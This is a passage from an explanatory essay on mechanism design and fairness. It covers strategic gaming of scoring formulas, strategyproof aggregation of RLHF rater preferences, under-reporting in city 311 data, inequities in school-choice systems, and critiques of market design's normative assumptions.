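| 70 | accepts everyone above 60, as intended | rejects qualified people between 60 and 65 |

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern is general. A designer who minimises errors will wrongly accept people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly reject people only from the group with higher costs.

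Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off, even the one that receives it. Suppose, for example, that the designer minds rejecting qualified people more than accepting unqualified ones, so she sets the bar at 65. She then pays half of group B's costs. Both groups now pay 0.1 per point, and she can raise the bar to 70 and make almost no errors. But a member of B with a score of 63, who used to pay 0.4, now pays 0.7, and one with 66, who used to pay nothing, pays 0.4. In group A, people between 55 and 60 lose the benefit, and those between 60 and 70 pay more. No applicant is better off. The designer gains if avoiding errors is worth more to her than the subsidy costs.

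Later researchers have tried to limit the unequal burden directly. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) limits the gap in burden when training the classifier. Ordinary fairness constraints may not help, because they ignore how people respond. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites work showing that such constraints can backfire when people change their data strategically.

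These models assume that people raise their scores by gaming the system, but some people raise them by improving. A student can get a higher exam score by learning test-taking tricks or by learning the subject. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a separate line of research that treats people's responses as genuine changes. If most responses are genuine, publishing the cutoff score may do some good, though the cutoff is still harder to reach for people with less time or money.

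### What does it cost to publish the formula?

Organisations often keep their formulas secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy also stops stakeholders from checking or challenging them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, as digital lenders do. To find out how hard each habit was to change, they paid participants to change it. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls.

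The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if a model guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. They told only some participants how the model worked. Disclosure made standard models' predictions 23% worse on average, but predictions from a model that accounted for how easily people could change each habit got only about 8% worse.

This suggests that a designer who plans for gaming can be open about how the system makes decisions, at least when the stakes are small. People might try harder to game the system when more is at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for benefits. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

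A formula can also harm people when nobody games it. Kenya's health insurance authority uses a model to predict people's incomes from their answers to questions about how they live. An investigation by Lighthouse Reports (2026) found that the system overcharges the poorest Kenyans and undercharges the wealthiest. The government had published the formula but not the details of the indicators or the survey data used to train the model, so outsiders could not easily check it.

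### How ratings become a reward

People also influence chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward function, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. In mechanism design terms, the raters' choices are the reports and the chatbot's behaviour is the outcome. Virtual democracy also learns from pairwise choices but keeps a separate model of each person, whereas RLHF often merges everyone's choices into one reward function.

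The usual formula for learning a reward r from choices between answers a and b is:

P(rater picks a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 1/2. Picking answer a three times out of four implies that its reward is about 1.1 higher, and picking it nine times out of ten implies a gap of about 2.2. A rater can therefore seem to care more by choosing more consistently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the incentive to exaggerate to this. In its model, the incentive disappears if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, because their choices then show only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

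Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a simple example of a profitable lie. To make it concrete, suppose Ines wants a chatbot to give short answers and Paul wants it to cite sources. Answer A scores 1/2 for brevity and 1/2 for sources, while answer B scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for sources. The system chooses the answer with the higher total value:

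| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ines | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to Paul | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to Ines if she pretends to dislike sources | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if she pretends | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both rate answers honestly, the system chooses A. But Ines, who doesn't care about sources, can rate answers as though she disliked sources. The system then chooses B, which raises her value from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves Paul with a value of 0.

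Raters can have a reason to lie even when the system doesn't add up separate rewards in this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, standard training works like a Borda count, which people can manipulate.

### How much damage can one rater do?

The damage can be much greater than in Ines's case. Suppose no rater can claim a weight above 10 for any feature, and ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.98 for accuracy, so it is worth 9.8 to them in total. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.99 for long words, which nobody values, and 0.01 for a feature that only an eleventh rater values, with a weight of 1. If she claims a weight of 10 for long words, B gets 9.9 and wins, although its true value to the whole group is 0.01.

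Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under an existing RLHF method. More ratings from the honest raters would not help, because the system's estimate of their preferences is already correct. But the example works only if those preferences are mild. If the ten raters had each given accuracy a weight of 2, their total of 19.6 would have defeated her.

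This calculation gives raters no extra weight for rating more answers. In practice, people who rate many answers can dominate the training data, according to Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences. A dishonest rater among them could do more harm.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof RLHF method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value, however much data it has. Their proof translates voting problems into RLHF problems so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategy-proof method must then follow one fixed rater, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

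Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. All ten share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Following one rater's preference gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 9.9. If the raters had largely agreed on their favourite, following one of them would have lost little value.

### A median-based remedy

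Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategy-proof:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own choices, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

As with the formula for nursery places, people can't pull a median towards their own view by exaggerating. If the system knew exactly what weights each rater was reporting, honesty would always be best. Because it has to estimate the weights, a rater may gain a little by lying, but the limit on this gain halves when she rates four times as many pairs.

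The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. This isn't true for Ines and Paul, who must choose between two answers, the shorter of which has no sources. A real chatbot faces similar trade-offs, since adding sources makes an answer longer.

The method also has to produce good results, and for this Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which may not be true. Suppose 60 raters slightly dislike safety warnings and give them a weight of −0.1, while 40 care about them a lot and give them a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the group as a whole would benefit from warnings, but the median is −0.1, so the chatbot would leave them out. Kleine Buening and colleagues have not tested the method on real raters.

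### Paying for honesty and effort

Another approach is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule and on peer prediction, which sets each rater's pay by comparing her answers with other people's. Peer prediction is useful for matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer to check against. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

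Organisations that use the same raters repeatedly can also reward them with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight of each rater's feedback over time, so that raters end up with more influence or pay by being honest than by lying.

Some raters just want to finish quickly rather than steer the model, and may approve an AI system's suggestions without checking them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes auditing a sample of their work and paying a bonus for careful checking. In its basic model, a rater's effort equals the chance of an audit times the bonus, so an organisation that halves the number of audits has to double the bonus to get the same effort. In simulations, the scheme still led raters to check their work when they responded to the bonus only 25–75% as strongly as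 the designer expected.

### Do people really rate strategically?

The studies of strategic raters use mathematical models and simulations, and do not document anyone misreporting preferences to steer an AI model. The closest evidence comes from music recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a player the researchers had built. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others only that the study was about tastes in music. They also gave participants different accounts of how the algorithm learned.

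Participants told that the algorithm gave most weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told that it tracked listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations used the buttons 3.6 more times than those who didn't. They also clicked on the player's dashboard more often, though they hadn't been told that these clicks were recorded, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. In a later survey, nearly half the participants said that they adapt their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so that the platform won't show them too many similar ones.

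Cen and colleagues provide good evidence that people change their feedback when they think they know how a system will use it. But the listeners were shaping their own recommendations and had no reason to outvote anyone. Pressing "like" more often may also give the algorithm better information. A rater who lies to change a chatbot that millions of people use is doing something different, and most paid raters may not care enough about the result to try.

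A simpler problem, with more direct evidence, is that some raters may have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two sets of ratings that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they would not cancel out. Removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should check whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Better incentives can encourage raters to think harder, but a strategy-proof rule only protects people who already know what they want.

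## Who manages to take part, and what can they say?

Asking people what they want helps them only if the question leaves room for their answer and they have the time and knowledge to give it. Families choosing schools submit a ranked list of them, with no space to give reasons or complain about the schools on offer. Writing a good list is also much harder for some families than for others.

### What a ranked list leaves out

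Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents in San Francisco and Oakland, California, where families can apply to any public school in their district. The researchers judge a preference language by three properties. Expressiveness is the range of needs people can communicate in it, cost is the effort this takes, and collectivism is how far combining individual answers can achieve a community's goals.

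A ranked list shows that a family prefers one school to another, but not why. One Oakland parent used to walk to school with their son, then started learning to drive because the bus took so long. A family in this position might rank the nearest school first even if they think a distant one is better. Robertson and colleagues warn that officials may assume such families haven't heard of the better school, and send them information instead of providing the transport they need.

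Another Oakland parent said her son was "becoming a different person" because of how his first-grade teacher treated him. The teacher lost the job, but the mother still had to rebuild her son's self-esteem. A parent who fears such treatment can leave a school off her list, but she can't use the list to ask the district to make the school safe for her child.

Some parents also have to put more work into writing a list than others. A single mother who had "not a clue" about public schools took a week-long class on how to apply and what to look for. Parents often found school tours the most useful source of information, but many couldn't take time off work or find childcare to attend them. They relied on friends or online groups instead. One San Francisco parent considered the parents on Facebook "very biased" but thought biased information was better than none.

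Most of the parents knew that the system was supposed to help integrate the schools, and many supported that aim in principle. But they could only rank schools for their own child. A ranking can't express the objection of one Oakland parent, who said of the under-resourced schools that other families avoid, "why would it be okay for me to have to put my baby there?"

The researchers found parents through online groups, community organisations and personal referrals, so the interviews show what kinds of difficulty arise but not how common each one is.

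Oakland also lets families rank no more than six schools. Limits like this make lists harder to interpret, as Beuermann and Pariguana (2026) show in *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools*. In Barbados, admission to secondary school depends on an exam. When a reform cut the number of schools parents could list, they left out the most selective ones, and their children ended up at much the same schools as before. If researchers assume that parents prefer every school they listed to every school they left out, they find no sign that parents value effective teaching once the quality of the other pupils is held constant. If they allow for parents leaving out schools that seem out of reach, they find in the same data that parents value both effective teaching and the quality of the other pupils. An official who took the lists at face value would therefore underestimate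 the demand for effective schools.

### What if every school on the list is bad?

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, had already argued that satisfying individual preferences over scarce places can work against distributive justice, which concerns how a group should divide limited resources among members with competing needs. They identify three assumptions behind systems that combine people's preferences:

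- each person has fixed preferences over the available options;
- these preferences cover everything relevant that the person needs and values;
- some way of combining them gives the result that is best for the group.

Their interviews in San Francisco cast doubt on the first assumption. The city had 72 elementary schools, and parents worked out what they wanted while researching them, often by asking other parents. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the "best", and these schools often had more white, well-off pupils. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school choice, cites evidence from New York that families' social contacts influence which schools they know about. A ranking therefore reflects a family's circumstances as well as its wishes. It may still be useful, because parents usually know more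 about their child than the district does.

The second assumption fails most clearly when every option is bad. Suppose a family can reach three schools, all short of teachers. If they rank the least bad one first and get it, the district counts that as a satisfied first choice. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council asked the district to create high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and protect local pupils' access to them, a request that a ranking can't express.

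San Francisco tried to help pupils in areas with low test scores by giving them priority at the schools they ranked. Most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. Priority helps only the pupils who apply, and Robertson and Salehi explain that some families can't travel to the highest-performing schools, while others don't want to send their children there because of racism in the classroom.

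Even a perfect ranking can't add places at good schools. *Who Gets What in Education* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters, 2026) uses data from New York's high schools to compare two ways of raising achievement. Reassigning pupils to the existing schools that would suit them best produced only modest gains, because effective schools have few seats. Replacing low-performing schools produced comparable gains. This supports the parents' council, since a district that focuses only on the assignment procedure may overlook an equally effective reform.

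As for the third assumption, San Francisco's schools would have remained segregated even if every child had got their first choice. This is a reason not to treat satisfied preferences as the goal, but it doesn't rule out using rankings. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences are a useful signal, especially among people with fairly equal power and resources. They suggest letting families weigh features such as distance and language programmes, comment on the order of priorities, and discuss the system's aims together. They also mention that technical analysis helped in 2014, when a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, used simulations to show San Francisco's officials that a proposed change to the priorities would make access less equal. The officials then decided against ranking local children above those from underserved neighbourhoods.

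### Turnout when taking part is free

Many public systems are free to use but still require time and knowledge. Garg argues that better-off people usually have more of both, so a system that follows stated preferences may direct public resources towards them. He asks when the information such a system gains is "worth it".

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund, such as a school gym or a park. Fewer than 100,000 people vote in New York City, out of almost eight million residents over the approximate voting age of ten. This implies a turnout below 2%, although the true rate depends on which council districts hold a vote.

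Low turnout matters more if voters differ from nonvoters. Some of the studies Garg cites suggest that turnout can differ by race, education, immigration status and home ownership, while another reports that participatory budgeting draws disadvantaged groups into civic life. Findings on whether participatory budgeting changes who gets the money are also mixed. The evidence of skewed results is stronger for systems where people report problems to the city.

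### Few problems or few reports?

New Yorkers send more than three million reports and requests a year to the city's 311 service, about problems such as potholes, fallen trees and floods. A neighbourhood that reports few fallen trees may have few of them, or its residents may not report the ones they see. The city can't tell which from the reports alone, because it doesn't see the trees that nobody reports.

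Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this problem by using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a tree is down. Any further reports about the same tree show how readily people in the area report such things. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per day, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ days. The rate can be estimated from all the incidents of one type:

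λ = (total reports after the first) / (total days observed after the first report)

The count for each incident stops when the city inspects it or after a set period. Suppose the residents of two neighbourhoods each report 50 fallen trees, and the city observes each tree for ten days after the first report:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Trees reported | 50 | 50 |
| Days observed | 500 | 500 |
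| Further reports | 50 | 150 |
| Reports per tree per day | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average wait for the first report | 10 days | 3.3 days |

The two neighbourhoods seem to have the same number of fallen trees, but those in Northside lie three times as long before anyone reports them. Northside probably also has more fallen trees that nobody reports.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. They checked it using storms, because they knew roughly when those had brought trees down. Some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and denser populations. Denser areas may report faster because more people walk past each tree, but incidents elsewhere still go unreported for longer.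 People also reported dangerous incidents much faster than minor ones, so the reports still help the city decide what is urgent.

New York also used to let residents request new street trees. Garg compared the requests from 2015 to 2024 with neighbourhood income and a heat vulnerability index, which he used as a measure of the need for shade. After controlling for population, he found that richer areas made more requests and that areas more vulnerable to heat made fewer, by about 149 for each extra point on the index. The city now plants on a regular cycle instead and gives priority to the most heat-vulnerable neighbourhoods.

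This comparison can't show whether people in hot neighbourhoods wanted fewer trees or just didn't ask for them. But the city had a separate measure of need, so it could see that the requests were a poor guide to where shade would help most. Many other decisions, such as which school suits a child, have no such measure.

### The school places that strong applicants missed

Kenny Peng and colleagues worked out which New York City high-school programmes would have admitted each pupil if she had applied and everyone else's list had stayed the same. They then compared the programme she got with better ones she could have got that were no further from her home. If 80% of pupils graduate at her programme and 95% at one of these alternatives, the gap in graduation rates is 15 percentage points.

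Among the most competitive applicants, this gap was almost twice as large for Black and Hispanic pupils as for Asian and white ones, according to Garg, who co-wrote the study. This held for several measures of quality, including graduation rates, college enrolment and how much a programme improves its pupils' results.

Viola Corradini and Clemence Idoux surveyed families to find out whether these pupils simply wanted something else. According to Garg, they concluded that the racial gaps come from differences in which good schools families know about and from preferences for classmates of the same race, rather than from some families caring less about quality. Because the gaps partly reflect preferences, it would be wrong to treat them entirely as a loss. The Oakland mother whose son's teacher treated him badly, for example, had good reason to care about more than graduation rates.

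Researchers can also compare families who made the same request. In New Orleans, Valant and Walker (2023) found that much of the gap in placements arose from what families requested, which could reflect either tastes or barriers such as transport. But among kindergarten applicants with the same first choice, Black and low-income children were still less likely to get it, which differences in taste can't explain. Priorities based on where families lived tended to favour advantaged applicants, and simulations showed that different priorities could improve access for less advantaged ones.

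Lee and Son (2023) modeled New York's school applications, allowing for families who overlook schools or misjudge their chances of admission, and found that school choice improves welfare across racial groups. This is a reason to improve the system rather than return to assigning pupils by address. But large gaps remain. Hong (2026), in *The achievement gaps in NYC's public schools, stat by stat*, reports that white and Asian pupils and those from richer families are still more likely to get into the high schools they prefer. That comparison doesn't count good schools that pupils never thought of listing.

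Less informed families can even do worse under school choice than they would without it. Andrew Kloosterman and Peter Troyan proved this for deferred acceptance in 2020, in a paper that Garg discusses. Suppose a city has one good school and one bad one, each with 100 seats and 100 children living nearby. In each neighbourhood, half the families know which school is good, and the other half choose the nearest. If the city assigned children by address, 50 children from uninformed families would attend the good school. If it instead used deferred acceptance with a lottery and no priority for local children, all 100 informed families would rank the good school first, and so would the 50 uninformed families who live near it. With 150 applicants for 100 seats, about 33 children from uninformed families would get in.

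Sincere families lose out under immediate acceptance because they don't strategise, whereas these families lose out because they know less about the schools. Kloosterman and Troyan also showed that well-designed priorities can prevent this harm. In the example, giving priority to local children would restore the 50 places but leave no room at the good school for anyone from the other neighbourhood.

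### Can better information close the gap?

The most direct remedy is to give people the information they lack. J-PAL's *Leveling the Playing Field for High School Choice* summarises an experiment in which pupils at New York middle schools received information, in several forms, about high schools. Every version made pupils less likely to rank a school with a low graduation rate first, and less likely to apply to any such school. This is also good evidence that their earlier choices did not reflect taste alone, since the information would have done little to change the applications of pupils who already knew their options.

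Families may also need to know their chances of admission. A survey in Chile, cited in *Allocating Students to Schools*, found that applicants who misjudge their chances stop looking for schools too early and submit lists that are too narrow. A strategy-proof procedure doesn't prevent this mistake. New York now shows each applicant whether their chance at a programme is high, medium or low, and warns those who haven't listed any programme where their chance is high.

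But advice that would help one pupil can fail when many follow it. Suppose a programme has 20 spare seats, and each of 100 pupils who haven't applied would be almost certain to get in if none of the others applied. If the city recommends the programme to all of them and 40 apply, 20 will miss out. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that if many pupils made the change that was best for each of them alone, many would end up with no place at all.

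Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, used New York data to simulate recommending every suitable programme to pupils at middle schools that send few children to high-performing high schools. If a fifth of the pupils followed the advice, acceptance rates fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programmes, even for pupils whom the city had told they had at least a 99% chance of admission. The advice worked worst for pupils with only one such programme within reach. Of those who applied to it because of the advice, 52% got in. The researchers then limited how many pupils would hear about each programme and gave priority to those with few alternatives, which raised the figure to 76%.

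A randomised trial tested the method during the 2025–26 admissions round. The city emailed the parents of 444 pupils a list of good programmes near home where their child had a high chance of admission. Another 822 pupils formed the control group.

| | Emailed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| Got a place at one | 5.6% | 3.3% |

For the control group, the figures refer to programmes that the method would have recommended. The increase in applications is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for an increase in places is weaker (p = 0.071). No recommended programme turned down any of the emailed pupils. In a small follow-up survey, the most common reason for ignoring the advice was that a programme's subject focus didn't suit the child. Chiang and colleagues therefore caution that getting a recommended place doesn't necessarily leave a pupil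 better off.

The trial covered few pupils, but the researchers also estimated how much such advice could achieve. Even if every family followed it, the 15 programmes in the trial could safely take only 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils. That is far more than the 42 who got in without advice in 2024–25, but more than four fifths of eligible pupils would still be left out. To place more of them, the city needs more good schools. The method protects pupils with high chances of admission, but newcomers can displace those with lower chances.

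Cities have tried outreach in other systems too. Organisers of participatory budgeting can aim advertisements at groups that vote less. Organisers of citizens' assemblies can go further and balance the group by age, education and other traits, because they choose the members from a pool of volunteers. In a budget vote, giving more weight to under-represented groups would conflict with the principle of one person, one vote. Garg considers such weighting more suitable when the vote only advises officials.

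### Better defaults and shorter menus

A good default helps even people who don't respond to outreach. School districts already need one for children who don't get a place at any school they ranked. Fordham (2026) reports in *NYC sends out nearly 100,000 Pre-K and 3-K offers* that fewer New York families got a preschool programme they hadn't ranked than the year before, and that the average journey for families whom the city placed by hand was due to fall by nearly a mile. These figures compare only two years, so changes in the number of places or applicants may explain some of the improvement. Garg also counts Feeding America's offer to bid on a food bank's behalf as a kind of default, although a food bank still had to ask for it.

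A district can also reduce the work of choosing by offering each family fewer schools. Boston developed short menus for each family, partly because having too many options led to long journeys and a lot of research. San Francisco planned to replace its citywide choice with zones drawn to reflect the city's diversity. Robertson and colleagues point out that if a menu had only one school, differences in how hard it is for families to research schools would have no effect. But families would then have no choice. Shorter menus also give the district more power, because it decides which schools to offer each family.

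Limiting the menu of schools offered to a family differs from limiting how many schools the family can list. In Barbados, parents could still choose from every school but could list fewer of them, so they had to judge which ones to include. A menu reduces the number of schools a family has to research, and the district can make sure that each menu includes a good school where the child has a realistic chance of admission. The evidence from Boston's menus and San Francisco's zones on how such changes affect less informed families is weaker than the evidence from New York's randomised trials.

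### Correcting for the people who don't ask

A city that knows who under-reports can adjust its response without waiting for people to report more. It can send more inspectors to Northside or install flood sensors. New York's parks department has worked with Liu and colleagues to use their estimates in its decisions.

The New York Public Library had a similar problem. Its readers can ask any branch to send a book to their local one. Garg and his colleagues found that readers in richer neighbourhoods used this service more, which depleted the collections of branches in poorer ones. They designed new rules for which branch supplies each book, so that the library could meet every request without depleting the same branches.

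Tree planting could combine need and preference in a similar way. Garg suggests that the city decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets, then let residents' requests influence where those trees are planted. A neighbourhood that sends few requests would still get its share, and people who know their street could say where shade is needed.

Families' school rankings are much harder to correct. Deferred acceptance assigns places directly from each family's ranking, and an official who moved a good school up a family's list would be overriding the choice the system was meant to give them. The district can improve the information families receive, the options they choose from, or the default, but it can't safely guess how a family would have ranked the schools with more time.

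### Can language models help people say what they want?

Language models might make preferences easier to state by letting people describe them in ordinary words. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies them to course allocation, in which university students compete for places and care about their whole timetables. A student choosing five courses out of 20 has 15,504 possible combinations, so she can't rank them all. Wharton, a business school, replaced its points auction with a system called Course Match after students in a laboratory experiment were happier with Course Match's results and thought them fairer. A later version added questions in which students compare two timetables at a time, which they find easier. A language model could answer some of these questions on a student's behalf.

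Business students probably know their courses better than a parent new to Oakland knows its schools. A model could turn that parent's description of her son into a ranked list of schools, but it might fill gaps in the description with assumptions about what similar parents want. The parents who know least about the schools would have the most trouble spotting its mistakes. The district would still receive only a ranked list, so a mother who asked for a safer classroom would have to rely on someone to pass on that request.

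### A sufficient service for people who stay silent

Garg proposes that cities keep asking people for their preferences and act on the answers, while still giving a "sufficient" service to those who don't take part. People who spend time taking part could still benefit, but nobody would get an unacceptable result for lack of time. He also suggests that asking may be worthwhile only when people's preferences vary more than their ability to take part. If most residents want much the same thing but only some have time to request it, a simple rule based on need could serve them better.

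New York's old system for requesting trees did badly on this test, because it favoured neighbourhoods that asked over hotter ones that didn't. The new planting cycle protects those who never ask, but it no longer draws on what residents know about their own streets. A school system would pass if a child whose parents had no time to research schools still got a place at a decent one within reach, which is possible only if the city has enough decent schools.

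The test doesn't define how good a service must be to count as sufficient. In the fallen-tree example, the city could inspect Northside every five days, so that no fallen tree went undiscovered for longer. But the inspectors would have less time for reports from Southside, and someone would have to decide how long a wait is acceptable in each place. Garg leaves this decision to policymakers and the public. If the city puts the question to a public meeting, the residents with the most free time are again likely to have the most influence.

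## Does mechanism design take political choices away from stakeholders?

The economists who helped Boston replace its school-assignment procedure in 2005 thought they had made it fairer, since parents no longer needed to know the tricks. Hitzig, also an economist, drew a less favourable lesson from the same reform. She argues that the economists brought a theory of justice into the city's schools along with the algorithm, and that the policymakers had different goals. She calls the distance between the two the normative gap. Her argument has four steps:

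1. A mechanism puts a theory of justice into practice, and Boston's puts into practice the theory that people should have equal opportunity for welfare.
2. The city's policymakers had other goals, including racial and distributive justice in a city that was already unjust.
3. The technical form of the design makes this difference hard to see.
4. Stakeholders therefore lose a way to object to the policy.

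### Equal opportunity for welfare

The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed in 1989 that justice requires people to have equally good prospects of getting what they want. On this view, someone who then does worse because of her own choices has suffered no injustice.

Boston's design follows a similar principle. The economists asked whether a procedure satisfied pupils' preferences without waste, whether any pupil lost a place to someone with a weaker claim, and whether families could safely rank schools honestly. All three tests start from families' rankings, and none measures what a school does for a child or who the child's classmates are.

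Suppose Ada and Joel both rank the same school first, and a lottery gives each an even chance at its last seat. Ada went to preschool for two years and lives near the school. Joel had no preschool and would need a 50-minute bus ride. If we compare only their lists and odds, the two children have equal opportunities. A district that wanted to make up for Joel's worse start might give him better odds or improve the school near his home.

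However, a city can use deferred acceptance and still treat Ada and Joel differently, because the procedure works with whatever priorities the district chooses. A child with a sibling at a school already has a better chance of getting in than other children. San Francisco gave priority to pupils from areas with low test scores, and Singapore combines a housing lottery with ethnic quotas. Any theory of justice in Boston's system therefore came from both the algorithm and the city's priorities, and the city could have changed the priorities without changing the algorithm.

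A narrower version of Hitzig's claim is harder to reject. Priorities change whose preferences the procedure satisfies, but success still means satisfying preferences. Robertson and Salehi's work in San Francisco showed that families can't ask for integrated schools through their rankings, so integration becomes part of the design only if an official adds it.

### An unjust starting point

Hitzig relies on John Rawls's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory concerns the principles that would govern a just society, assuming that people follow them and conditions are favourable, while non-ideal theory concerns what to do in a society that falls short. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 2005 that ideal theory can work as ideology, because it sets aside the history of oppression that a theory of justice ought to address.

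Treating children equally and repairing past neglect can require very different admissions policies. Suppose a city has 100 places at good schools and 200 children who want them, half of whom live in neighbourhoods the city has long neglected. In past years, children from those neighbourhoods got 20 of the places. An equal lottery would give them about 50, which ends the unequal treatment but does nothing about its effects. Repairing the damage might mean reserving 70 places for them until the gap in results has closed. The city can't determine which policy is right by analysing families' lists of preferred schools.

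Boston had an obvious need for non-ideal theory, since a judge had ordered busing in 1974 to desegregate its schools. It is less clear that policymakers wanted the new assignment procedure to address racial injustice. The city had dropped racial preferences six years earlier, and in 2005 officials defended the reform mainly as simpler and safer for parents. A district can also care about racial justice without expecting its assignment procedure to achieve it.

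After the wider consultation, the School Committee adopted the new algorithm but none of the six plans for redrawing the school zones. The algorithm may have let officials look active while avoiding a harder decision. But they might have rejected the zone plans anyway, in which case the algorithm didn't take any choice away from stakeholders.

### Can a designer stay neutral?

Two years before Hitzig's article, *Ethics and Market Design* (Li 2017) proposed a way for designers to avoid imposing their own theory of justice. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Li thinks this standard is too narrow to use alone, and that many policymakers don't accept it anyway. For example, the standard has trouble explaining why it is wrong to exploit a desperate person who willingly agrees to a bad deal. It also leaves out the value of choosing. Li thinks a university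 should let students choose their courses even if it could predict which ones they wanted.

His alternative is "informed neutrality", which divides the work into three parts:

- f connects each design to its consequences;
- g describes the design and its consequences in morally relevant terms, such as "efficient, but not private";
- v turns these descriptions into a verdict on whether to adopt the design.

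Market designers work on f and g and leave v to policymakers, stakeholders and ethicists. In Joel's case, a designer might report, without recommending a plan to the district, that one plan gives both children equal odds, while another doubles the odds of children without preschool and lengthens the average journey by six minutes.

Some moral disagreements turn out to be about what outcomes a mechanism would produce. A person may oppose a market in kidneys because she expects prices to be low and only the poor to sell. She might change her mind if she learnt that prices would be high and well-off people would sell too. Designers can also show that a demand is impossible to meet. For example, no procedure for assigning school places can guarantee both that no pupils would want to swap places and that none would lose a place to someone with lower priority. A policymaker might feel obliged to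 find such a procedure, but she can't have a duty to provide it because it doesn't exist.

Li illustrates the method with an invented conversation about an auction. One adviser suggests making bidder A, who probably values the object more, bid $110 to beat a bid of $100 from B. The policymaker, Solomon, says this seems unfair. The other adviser explains that the rule treats the bidders unequally but makes their expected gains more equal, and asks which kind of fairness he means. Solomon then mentions for the first time that A needs the object for a device to treat a chronic illness. The adviser's question helps Solomon work out what he cares about, but no one in the conversation consults A.

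Li's proposal could narrow the gap between designers and policymakers, but it does much less for a parent whom neither consults. This is its main weakness as a reply to Hitzig. Minimalist market design has the same limit, since it relies on insiders to define an institution's mission.

Li also concedes that designers can't examine every possible design, so they need values to decide which ones to examine. If they don't state these values, they will fall back on familiar ones, such as revenue or total welfare. Economists have defined many kinds of fairness precisely, but Li lists protection from exploitation among the ideas that still need formal work. A policymaker who chooses from the properties that designers have already studied will tend to overlook properties they haven't studied.

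### Do formal models hide political choices or expose them?

Hitzig explains how a technical design can change politics using performativity, the idea that economic theories help create the world they describe. For example, once a city assigns school places by ranked lists, it can start to measure success by how many families get their first choice. Technical terms can also mislead. Economists say that a procedure "eliminates justified envy" if no pupil loses a place to someone with lower priority. A parent might take this to mean that no child has good reason to envy another, which is a much stronger claim.

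*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite case. It points out that officials often work with vague standards, such as "the best interests of the child". Vagueness can help politicians pass a law when no majority would agree on anything more specific, but it leaves the real decision to whoever applies the law, often out of public view. A computer needs exact instructions, so someone has to write the decision down, and other people can then dispute it.

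Suppose a city wants to keep families from losing their homes and can afford to help one household:

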